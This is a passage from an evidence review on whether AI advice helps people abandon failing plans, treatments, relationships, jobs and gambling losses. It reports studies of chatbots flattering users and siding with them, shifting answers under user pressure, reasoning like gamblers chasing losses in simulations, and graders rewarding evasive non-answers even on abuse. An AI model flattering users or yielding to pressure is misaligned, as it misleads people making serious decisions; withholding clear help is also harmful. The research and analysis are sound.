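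A chatbot may also give poor advice despite having a good forecast. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed language models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, although the models' estimates of its chances barely changed. A user's hopeful message might have a similar effect on advice about a losing share, but Zheng did not test messages. Greubel and colleagues found that chatbots could steer people towards the worse of two funds, so an investor might follow bad advice to hold as readily as good advice to sell.

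## Does AI help doctors and patients stop treatment that is not working?

At the University of Pennsylvania, a system that scored patients' risk of death and sent reminders got cancer doctors to talk with more of their sickest patients about what they wanted from treatment. Fewer patients then received cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life, though it is uncertain how much of that fall the system caused. This is close to direct evidence because the doctors were making real decisions, but the system wasn't a chatbot and never advised anyone to stop treatment.

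The evidence about chatbots is indirect. Researchers have tested whether doctors follow language models' wrong diagnoses and whether models can spot drugs that a patient should stop taking.

### Doctors and sunk costs

Doctors may be less prone to the sunk-cost effect at work than other people are in everyday life. Bornstein, Emler and Chapman (1999), in *Rationality in medical treatment decisions*, gave 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) four medical stories and four everyday ones. In one medical story, a drug for acid reflux isn't working and makes the patient drowsy, and the doctor must decide whether to continue it. The researchers varied how much time or money had gone into the current plan and who had chosen it. Residents rated the case for switching and two arguments for staying with the current plan (avoiding waste and being consistent).

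The amount already invested did not significantly affect the ratings in the medical stories, but both the residents and 40 undergraduates showed a sunk-cost effect in the everyday stories. In the medical stories, residents saw more merit in consistency when the doctor had started the treatment herself than when a colleague had, which resembles Staw's finding about responsibility.

With only 36 residents, the study could have missed a modest effect, but a larger survey also found no sunk-cost effect. Braverman and Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Assessment of the sunk-cost effect in clinical decision-making*, asked 389 health care providers for a recommendation in one of four versions of a case, which differed in what had already been invested. The providers over-compensated, which suggests that past investment made them more inclined to stop, possibly too early. More than one in ten still recommended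 continuing an ineffective treatment, probably for reasons other than sunk costs.

Both studies used written cases, and a doctor may find it easier to be detached about an imaginary patient. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (2026) gives a more lifelike example. After two failed keyhole repairs, a surgeon offers a young patient a third instead of rebuilding the bone. But the surgeon is convinced that a few technical changes will make the operation work, so the offer could come from overconfidence about the third repair and have little to do with the two that failed.

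Patients may be more prone to the sunk cost fallacy than their doctors. The dissertation *The sunk cost fallacy and individual differences in health decisions* found the fallacy in a mostly Mexican American sample's responses to health stories. If that result is typical, an AI adviser might help more by talking to the patient than to the doctor.

### Other reasons treatment continues

Hope is one reason doctors continue treatment that is not working. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) write in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* that cancer doctors fail to spot more than half of the patients who have only 6 to 12 months left. Doctors who expect a patient to live for years have a reason to continue based on the future benefit they expect, even though their forecast is wrong.

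Doctors may also fear that a patient will feel abandoned if treatment stops. Habit influences doctors too. Berndt and colleagues reported in 2015 that about two-thirds of a typical doctor's antipsychotic prescriptions were for the same drug, and that doctors had different favourites. And if an insurer pays a clinic for each infusion, the clinic earns more by continuing treatment.

An AI adviser could address some of these reasons better than others. A better forecast might correct false hope, and a reminder might interrupt a habit. But a forecast does not change what the clinic earns from the next infusion, and a doctor who fears abandoning a patient needs something else to offer, such as palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress.

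### A risk score and a reminder

Manz and colleagues wanted doctors to have more "serious illness conversations", structured talks about what patients understand of their outlook and what matters most to them. Every Thursday, an algorithm used electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The clinicians then received three prompts:

- an email showing how many of these conversations they had held recently and how that compared with their colleagues
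- a list of up to six patients due the following week whose estimated risk was at least 10%
- a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment, unless they had opted out.

All nine cancer clinics in the trial started without the system, then received it in random order over the following weeks. This let the researchers compare clinics that had the system with clinics still waiting for it.

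In the first results, doctors recorded serious illness conversations at 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits with the system and 3.6% without it. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the increase lasted, with similar figures of 13.5% and 3.4% after 40 weeks. Most high-risk patients' visits still had no recorded conversation.

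The trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the reminders. Clinicians had received weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year before the trial, so those comparisons alone probably don't explain the rise. But the same text messages might have worked as well with a simpler list of patients, such as everyone whose cancer had spread.

The 2023 report also examined the treatment of 1,188 patients who died. Of those whose last visit came before their clinic had the system, 10.4% received chemotherapy or a type of immunotherapy in their last 14 days of life, compared with 7.5% of those whose last visit came afterwards. Other outcomes, including admission to intensive care and use of hospices, did not differ detectably.

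The evidence for the fall in late drug treatment is weaker than it first appears. The odds of receiving these drugs fell by about 30% in the raw figures, but by an estimated 75% after the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Every clinic had the system for the last 24 weeks, so there were no clinics without it to compare against during that time. The final weeks also fell in the early COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted cancer care.

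If the predictions caused the fall, it should be clearest among the patients the algorithm flagged. The share of these patients receiving late drugs fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The raw fall was larger among patients the algorithm had not flagged, from 12.9% to 6.3%, but the group without the system was very small and the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance. (These two percentages are based on different patient counts from other outcomes in the same table. With the other counts, the fall is even larger.) Doctors may have started thinking differently about all their patients, or something else may have changed.

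About 35% of flagged patients had died by the end of the study. Because most were still alive, a flag is a good reason to talk with a patient but not to stop treatment.

### When the model is wrong

Treatments sometimes fail because the diagnosis was wrong, so a language model that suggests a better diagnosis could help a doctor change the treatment. But automation bias could lead the doctor to accept a worse diagnosis.

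*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

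Doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The training evidently did not fully protect doctors from the errors. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without AI.

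That missing comparison matters because doctors often make the same mistakes as a model without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

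Citing sources doesn't solve the problem either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout that cites medical texts for its answers. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

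When doctors were right at first and CORA was wrong, those who thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support in at least one citation kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been the harder ones. Still, the result is worrying for decisions about failing treatment, because a model can probably find a real paper that seems to support another round of almost any treatment.

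Everyday practice may be safer than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared information before real consultations. The specialists' notes showed no sign that they had copied its assessments, and their treatment plans didn't differ detectably from those of specialists without it. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how the specialists would have handled bad advice.

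### When the doctor and the model are both wrong

When a doctor and an AI model agree on a wrong answer, the doctor may stop looking, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls this false confirmation and distinguishes it from two other errors.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | What goes wrong | Name of the error |
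|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The doctor rejects the AI's diagnosis | True conflict |
| Right | Wrong | The doctor switches to the AI's diagnosis | False conflict |
| Wrong | Wrong | The doctor keeps the wrong diagnosis | False confirmation |

Rosenbacke asked 11 doctors to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with an explanation added. The AI was designed to be wrong 40% of the time. When it made the same mistake as a doctor, the doctor almost never reconsidered, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

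That share is high partly because the AI was so often wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight, and the published counts imply that CORA and the doctor were both wrong at first in 44 of the 736 decisions. The doctor's final answer was wrong in all 44, which account for about a third of the wrong final answers. In some of the 44, CORA and the doctor may have given different wrong answers, in which case CORA did not confirm the doctor's mistake.

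The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, because the doctor was wrong before seeing its answer. The harm comes when the AI's answer keeps the doctor from taking a next step, such as ordering another test or asking a colleague, but neither study measured what doctors would have done without the AI.

Rosenbacke's finding is relevant to a dispute over whether AI can provide a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel proposed that it can, and that a case needs further review only when the AI disagrees markedly with the doctor. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues object that this overlooks the danger of false confirmation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to a related article by Rosenbacke, accept that these errors matter but want researchers to count the cases where agreement was correct too. They add a fourth type of error, in which the doctor and AI are both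 right but the doctor then switches to a wrong answer, which happened in 3.9% of cases in their data.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI model is stronger evidence when their judgments are independent. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about whether a treatment is working. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they will be right about 94% of the time. If the model just follows the doctor's notes, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. When an oncologist writes "responding well" in the notes and then asks a model to review them, the model may only repeat her opinion.

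### Asking a model what to stop

Most research on language models and stopping treatment is probably fairly routine, because doctors already have written criteria for when to stop. Deprescribing means withdrawing medicines under medical supervision when their likely harm outweighs their benefit. Lists such as the Beers criteria and STOPP name drugs that are often unsuitable for older people, but working through them takes time that emergency doctors rarely have. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) gives this task to language models. *RxReduce* (2026) describes an agent that looks for patients who could stop taking proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

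In *ChatGPT's Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education*, ChatGPT identified all eight unsuitable drugs in an invented patient's list but missed three of seven cases in which a drug could worsen one of the patient's diseases. Although one invented patient is very little evidence, the pattern is plausible because a model can spot an unsuitable drug by its name alone, but must consider both the drug and the disease to find an interaction.

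This kind of help could work well when treatment continues out of habit. A patient may take a pill for years because nobody has reviewed whether she still needs it, and a model can check every pill on her list. But a list of medicines doesn't show what the patient wants, which doctors must consider under some definitions of deprescribing.

Decisions about ending intensive treatment or trying another fertility cycle are harder, and the details in the prompt matter more. The results of past treatment are often evidence of whether future treatment will work. Suppose, for example, that half of couples have a 30% chance of success in each fertility cycle, the other half have a 5% chance, and nobody can tell which couples are in which group. A couple's chance in the first cycle is 17.5%. After three failures, they are more likely to be in the second group, and their chance in the fourth cycle is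 only about 12%. A model that becomes less encouraging after three failures may therefore be reasoning correctly.

To test for the effect of sunk costs, researchers would therefore have to state the chance of success in the next cycle and vary only how much the couple had already paid or how long they had been trying.

The family's wishes need the same care. "Dad always said he'd want every chance" is evidence of what the patient values, whereas "we can't give up on him now" may mostly express the family's distress. Both could lead a model to recommend more treatment, but only the first is a good reason to do so. Models are probably susceptible to the second kind of message, since they gave desperate users more encouragement in Shin and colleagues' experiment. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that six models diagnosed less accurately when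 simulated patients expressed biased views about their illness. That study tested diagnosis, so it is only weak evidence about advice on stopping treatment.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction of death can lead doctors to stop treatment, and stopping can cause the death, which makes the prediction look accurate. This danger could affect many systems, since predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026).

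Suppose 30% of a group of intensive-care patients would survive if doctors kept treating them, and none would survive if doctors stopped. In the past, doctors stopped early for 80 out of every 100 such patients, regardless of their individual chances. All 80 died, and so did 14 of the other 20. An algorithm trained on these records will estimate that the next such patient has a 94% chance of dying, when the true figure with continued treatment is 70%.

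If doctors regard a 94% predicted risk of death as hopeless and stop treating everyone in the group, all the patients will die. An ordinary accuracy check compares predictions with outcomes, so it will not show that the predictions were too pessimistic. If the developers retrain the algorithm on the new records, it will predict death with certainty, and nobody will discover that three in ten of these patients could have lived.

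Leaving out the patients whose treatment stopped would fix the records in this example, because the doctors chose whom to stop treating without regard to their chances. But real doctors tend to continue with patients who look stronger, so the remaining records would overstate how well treatment works for everyone else. Where doctors are unsure how long to continue, a trial could randomly assign patients to a shorter or longer period of treatment before anyone decides whether to stop. Hospitals could also record why each patient's treatment ended, so that developers can at least tell which deaths followed a decision to stop.

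To decide whether to stop a treatment, a doctor needs to compare the patient's risk of death with it and without it. One of those forecasts alone isn't enough, even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of dying with treatment and a 99% chance without it, while another's chances are 30% and 32%. A system that ranked patients by their risk of death would flag the first for stopping, even though treatment raises her chance of survival by 9 percentage points and the second patient's by only 2.

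Manz and colleagues' system avoided the worst of this problem because it prompted a conversation and left the treatment decision open. But their figures on late drug treatment can't rule out harm, because they include only people who died and leave out any patient whom chemotherapy kept alive. If some patients stopped a drug that was working and died sooner, the share receiving drugs in their last 14 days could fall, which would look like an improvement.

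Doctors also find it harder to learn from wrongly stopping treatment than from wrongly continuing it. Everyone can see a patient suffer through a useless treatment, but if a doctor stops a useful one, the patient dies as expected, and the doctor may become more confident about stopping next time.

### When a patient has good reason to continue

Two patients with the same outlook can reasonably make opposite choices. Suppose a harsh drug raises the chance of living another four months from 10% to 20%. A woman whose first grandchild is due in four months may think the extra chance is worth weeks of nausea. Another patient may prefer to spend those weeks at home without the drug. Both are weighing future harms and benefits, so neither is falling for the sunk-cost effect.

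A patient who says "I've fought this for three years and I'm not stopping now" may be using sunk-cost reasoning. She may also want to be someone who fought to the end, which is a wish about the rest of her life. An adviser can't tell from that sentence alone and would have to ask what she hopes the next treatment will give her.

Her answer might show that she is mistaken about the facts. If she expects a cure from a drug that can only slow the disease, her choice to continue doesn't yet reflect her considered values, because she doesn't know what she is choosing. An honest forecast would leave her better informed, whether or not it led her to stop.

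For this reason, the share of patients who stop treatment is an even poorer measure of good advice in medicine than in business. The better measure is whether patients get the treatment they would choose if they understood their chances. Manz and colleagues recorded whether conversations took place and which drugs patients received near death. They did not ask patients about their quality of life or distress, and they call for future studies to do so.

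## Does AI advice help people leave jobs, relationships and losing bets?

People often follow a chatbot's advice about their personal lives, but no published study appears to have measured whether this helps them leave jobs or relationships they would be better off leaving, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers in a British trial asked people whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but didn't count how many left a job or a partner. Other studies tested how models judge conflicts, respond to pressure or place bets of their own.

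A direct study would be hard to run, because nobody can calculate the right answer to "Should I leave?" The café owner can compare the £15,000 she still has to spend with the earnings she expects, but someone considering a divorce can't put a figure on ten more years of marriage and will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

Comparing people who left with people who stayed doesn't show whether leaving helped, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The economist Steven Levitt adds that even forcing a random half of 1,000 married couples to divorce would not be very informative, since many would have been happy together. An adviser is most likely to influence people who can't decide, so Levitt studied such people in *Heads or Tails* (2020).

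### A coin toss as an adviser

In January 2013, Levitt launched a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

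The result of the coin toss had nothing to do with anyone's job or partner, but it still influenced what people did. For decisions that outside raters considered important, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to report making the change than people who got tails. After two months, the difference was 6 points for quitting a job and 17 for breaking up.

Because the coin landed at random, Levitt could use it to estimate how making a change affected happiness. After six months, heads had raised the share of people who had quit their jobs by 7 percentage points. Levitt's figures imply that it had also raised average happiness by about 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by getting some people to quit, the whole increase came from those people, and dividing 0.36 by 0.07 gives their average gain, about 5.2 points. The same method gives a gain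 of 2.7 points for breaking up and 2.2 for all the important decisions together. At two months, none of these changes had produced a clear gain in happiness.

A gain of 5.2 points is hard to believe, since it would raise someone's happiness from 4 to about 9. The margins of error are also very wide, running from about 0.7 to 9.7 points for quitting a job and from about 0.2 to 5.2 for breaking up. The results therefore suggest that leaving helped these people, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

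Dividing by a number as small as 0.07 also magnifies any bias about 14 times. Suppose some people who got heads quit, regretted it and ignored the survey. If their absence raised the average happiness of the heads group by just 0.1 points, the estimated benefit of quitting would rise by 1.4 points. Many people were missing, because Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months. (Some participants never got that survey because the experiment ended first.)

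The participants were also unusual. Most came to the site through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books, and they tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to let a coin influence a major decision. Levitt considers whether such people might be especially slow to make obvious changes, which would exaggerate the benefit of leaving. He replies that, if so, they should have become happier within two months, but they did not.

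In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide, which goes further than his evidence. The estimates for going back to school and having a child were close to zero or negative, though very uncertain, and he didn't measure how the partners of people who broke up felt. The results also apply only to people who were undecided, so they don't justify a chatbot encouraging everyone who complains about a job to resign.

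They also do not show that sunk costs were keeping people from leaving. Someone may stay in a bad job because she fears the unknown rather than because of the years she has already spent there.

### What holds couples together

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the investment model around 1980 to explain why some people stay in unhappy relationships. In this model, people are more committed when they are more satisfied, when their alternatives are worse, and when they have invested more in the relationship. Investments include time, shared friends, a home and anything else that would be lost or worth less after a break-up. A large investment can therefore keep a dissatisfied person committed even when the alternatives are fairly good.

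Many of these investments can still be lost, so they are not sunk costs. A couple who separate may lose their home, their friends and daily life with their children, which are all relevant reasons to stay. The eight years they have spent together are not, because they can't get those years back either way. Similarly, a pension payment due next spring is relevant to whether someone should leave a job, but the years of training that led to the job are not relevant in themselves. A chatbot that dismissed every such reason as the sunk cost fallacy would push some people to leave too soon.

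### How many people follow personal advice

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, provides the best evidence on whether people act on such advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the UK to choose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies or interests.

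Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Other models rated the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and over 60% of the people given the highest-stakes advice said they had followed it. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

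People reported their own behaviour, and following advice about a bad job could mean just updating a CV, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of unhappy employees would resign if a chatbot told them to. The high rate in the hobby group suggests that people readily say they have followed easy suggestions.

The advice didn't make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later.

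Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the advice was better than no advice. The trial may also have ended too soon to show the benefits of leaving. In Levitt's study, the gain in happiness was clear after six months but not after two, so someone who took good advice to leave a marriage might well feel no better after three weeks.

### Whether a chatbot should answer the question

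In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The company said this new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" would arrive soon.

A good argument for this policy is that the right choice depends on what the user values, and the chatbot has usually heard only her side. But questions alone may not help people who are influenced by what they have already invested. In the Behavioural Insights Team's hotel experiment, a chatbot that only asked questions did not reduce the number of people who chose the worse room. Weighing pros and cons could work better if the user compares what staying and leaving would be like from now on.

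*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, treats refusing to engage with such a question as a failure. In one case, a parent of two has fought with a partner every day for six months and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A reply fails if it only says "both options have merit" or "only you can decide". A good reply must suggest ways to compare the two options and describe signs that would favour one over the other. A chatbot could do this and still leave the decision to the parent, so the test doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's policy.

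But sometimes the chatbot probably should give an answer. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) asked five models 100 questions about decisions such as breaking up, quitting a job and moving abroad. In one question, the user's partner constantly humiliated them and tried to control them. GPT-4o graded the replies for safety with a scheme that rewarded open-ended questions and penalised replies that presented one course of action as the only correct one.

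Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest safety score on break-ups, at 81%, compared with 100% for o4-mini. Cahyono and Subramanian explain that Claude often lost points for being directive, for example by telling users to leave clearly abusive relationships. Counsellors have good reasons to let clients decide for themselves, but training a model to score well on this scheme might make it less willing to tell someone to leave when leaving is clearly right.

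### Agreeing with the person who is present

A chatbot that gives its opinion may simply side with the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. Using another Claude model as the judge, the company found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships.

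Anthropic describes two common patterns in Claude's relationship advice. Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, which could push someone to leave a good relationship. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to, which could keep someone pursuing a person who isn't interested.

Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to users pushing back, but pushback accounts for very little of the difference from other areas. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback were all that mattered, the rate in relationship conversations would be about 11% (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%), not 25%. Users' one-sided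 accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, may matter more.

Anthropic used invented relationship conversations to train its next models. It then tested those models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because it changed other things too.

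Cahyono and Subramanian asked models whether a user should make a change, with answers on a scale from "no" to "yes". After the model answered, the user said what they wanted and demanded agreement. Most models moved towards the answer the user wanted. When the user didn't want to make the change, some models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed its answers under any kind of pressure.

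For questions about quitting a job or breaking up, "no" means staying, so the pattern could mean that the models are especially ready to support people who want to stay. It could also arise because an answer that starts near "yes" has more room to move down than up. The results also combine these questions with others about having children and making investments, and all five models are now old.

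### Do models lean towards staying or leaving?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether AI advice helps people leave jobs or relationships. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* found that in moral dilemmas, models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, and more strongly than people did. PsyPost reports that the same bias appeared in more realistic dilemmas. If it extends to personal advice, models will tend to favour staying, because leaving usually requires action.

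However, most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the dilemma was worded. A user might therefore get advice to stay if she asks "Should I leave?" and to leave if she asks "Should I stay?"

Models may also favour repairing relationships. *ELEPHANT* includes a post from someone whose friends went on holiday without them, even though the poster had earlier taken the blame to protect those friends. A human adviser wrote that one friend had treated the poster badly, whereas GPT suggested an open conversation with him. GPT's advice may well be better, and one example can't establish a general tendency. But an adviser that always recommends another conversation could keep someone in a hopeless relationship for years, even if it never tells them to stay.

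Several studies have measured whom models blame in a conflict, which matters because people may be more inclined to leave a partner they think is at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed the verdict in about 24% of cases, compared with 7.5% for superficial edits. So a husband and wife who each describe the same argument to a chatbot could both hear that the other was wrong.

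The partner's gender can matter too. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changed the gender of the people in online posts about conflicts. Models judged the other person more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict when that person was a woman. More than half of the verdicts that changed in the woman's favour involved romantic partners. So a man could get a different judgment about the same behaviour depending on whether he had a girlfriend or a boyfriend.

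Cautious wording may hide these problems from users. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) studied how models interpret ambiguous social situations. In 63 of 72 responses, the model used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still built its answer around a single interpretation. For example, a chatbot might say that a distant partner "may" be losing interest, then spend the rest of its reply on how to cope with rejection, even though the partner might only be tired.

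Therapists quoted in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) worry about couples who use chatbots as judges. Steven Buchwald, who runs a counselling practice in Manhattan, says that asking AI who is right can reassure someone for a while but make it harder to reconcile. Some therapists also say that quoting a chatbot during an argument can make a partner feel outnumbered. In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, three people say chatbots contributed to their breakups. These accounts can't show whether the relationships would have lasted without the chatbots, or whether it would have been better if they had.

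Blame is also an imperfect guide to whether someone should leave. People can forgive a partner who was clearly wrong, and two people who have both behaved well may still want incompatible lives. Researchers could run a better test by giving a model each partner's account of the same relationship and asking both "Should I leave?" and "Should I stay?" They would need to include good relationships as well as bad ones.

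### Winning back a gambling loss

In gambling, the right answer can usually be worked out because the odds are often known. Suppose a woman brought £1,000 to a casino and has lost £800 of it at roulette. She plans to bet the remaining £200 until she has either £1,000 again or nothing.

The casino has an advantage on every bet, so on average she will finish with less than £200. A 20% chance of getting back to £1,000 would by itself average £200 (0.2 × £1,000), so her chance must be below 20%, however she arranges her bets. Losing £800 makes winning feel urgent but doesn't improve her odds.

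If she asks a chatbot for the best way to turn £200 into £1,000, the answer could be accurate but harmful. A few large bets give her a better chance than many small ones, because they expose her money to the casino's advantage fewer times. But telling her this helps her try to win back the £800, when the better advice is to go home with £200.

Language models can themselves reason like gamblers chasing losses. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models in simulated gambling games. Phrases about winning money back became more common in five of the models when they could choose how much to bet, and in all six when the prompt gave them a goal. In some responses after a loss, the model set a new goal of recovering its original money and used that goal to justify a much larger bet.

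The researchers counted phrases such as "win back", which could also appear in warnings against chasing losses, though they checked the count with two other methods. The experiment is only indirect evidence about advice, because the models were betting for themselves. But the effect of giving the models a goal is still worrying, because a gambler who writes "I just need to get my £800 back" gives the chatbot a similar goal.

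Researchers could test the advice itself by keeping the remaining £200 and the odds the same and changing only the loss the user mentions, from nothing to £800.

### When the conversation becomes an investment

Someone who has discussed a decision with the same chatbot for weeks has also put hours into the conversation. Those hours are a sunk cost, but the chatbot may still have useful information about her situation. If she asked someone else, she might have to spend an hour explaining everything again, which is a future cost.

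People can become attached to a chatbot without clearly deciding to. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a BBC Science Focus article, describes a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts whom Tait calls Vera. In 2023, Vera began using AI for small tasks, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude were telling each other "I love you". "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened."

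Vera's story shows how someone can become deeply involved through a series of small steps, none of which felt like a major choice. It doesn't show that she stays in the relationship because of the time she has already spent, or that leaving would be better for her, since she may simply enjoy it.

Other people have ended romances with AI companions, including some of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026). Breaks in continuity were a major cause of conflict and break-ups. One person, for example, opened the app to find that part of a conversation had disappeared. This fits Rusbult's model, in which people become less committed when they lose what they have invested. But a companion without that history may also be worse company in future, which would be a reason to leave whatever they had already invested. Some of the others left because the relationship took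 too much time, or because they no longer needed support after exams or a break-up.

Repeated use can make people feel closer to a chatbot within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship topics with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had personal information from a survey, and a third had neither. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. During a two-day pilot, the researchers saw the model heighten the emotion in some conversations, so they changed its instructions to prevent this.

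People who come to see a chatbot as more competent may give its advice more weight, even if the advice hasn't improved. The experiment didn't test whether they would find it harder to stop using the chatbot, or whether the time they had spent on it was the reason.

Earlier replies can also make it harder for a chatbot to change its position. Anthropic says Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes a sycophantic conversation hard to correct. If a chatbot has spent three weeks agreeing that a user's partner is to blame, it may keep blaming the partner when she asks whether she has been unfair. She may then take its consistency as a sign of careful thought.

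In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminders might help someone who has lost track of time, but OpenAI's announcement gave no evidence that they do. A break also leaves the conversation unchanged, so a user who returns the next morning could carry on with the same one-sided account and the same advice.

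## Which forms of AI advice make it easier to stop when stopping is right?

Users can change how they ask a chatbot for advice, and developers can change its instructions, when it speaks and whether it recommends anything. Only the Behavioural Insights Team's hotel experiment appears to have compared any of these designs on a sunk-cost decision, and a recommendation worked better than questions in that experiment. The other evidence is indirect, but it suggests that hiding which answer the user hopes for may work better than telling a chatbot to be critical, since that instruction can make it wrongly discouraging instead of wrongly encouraging.

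### Rewording the question

A user can leave out what she has spent and write as if a stranger needed the advice. As an illustration, here is a message the café owner might send, before and after rewording:

- **Before:** "I've put £40,000 and two years of my life into this café. Finishing it will cost another £15,000. How do I make sure it wasn't all for nothing?"
- **After:** "A half-built café needs another £15,000 before it can open, and a rival has opened across the street. The owner expects to earn £9,000 in all and would get nothing by stopping. Her builder's last job cost a third more than he quoted. Should she finish or stop?"

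The second message leaves out the £40,000 but keeps the builder's overrun, because the overrun helps to predict the remaining cost. If she left out everything about the past, the chatbot would probably accept the £15,000 quote, even though £20,000 is more likely.

Leaving out the sum already invested may make little difference with some models. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B gave almost the same answers with and without a sentence about past investment, but the model was making the decision itself rather than advising a user.

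Another common suggestion, asking "Would I start this today?", can give the wrong answer. If the café will earn £25,000, nobody should start it from scratch for £55,000, but the owner should still pay £15,000 to finish it. A better question is, "If someone gave me this half-built café, would I pay £15,000 to finish it?" No one appears to have published a test of either question on a chatbot.

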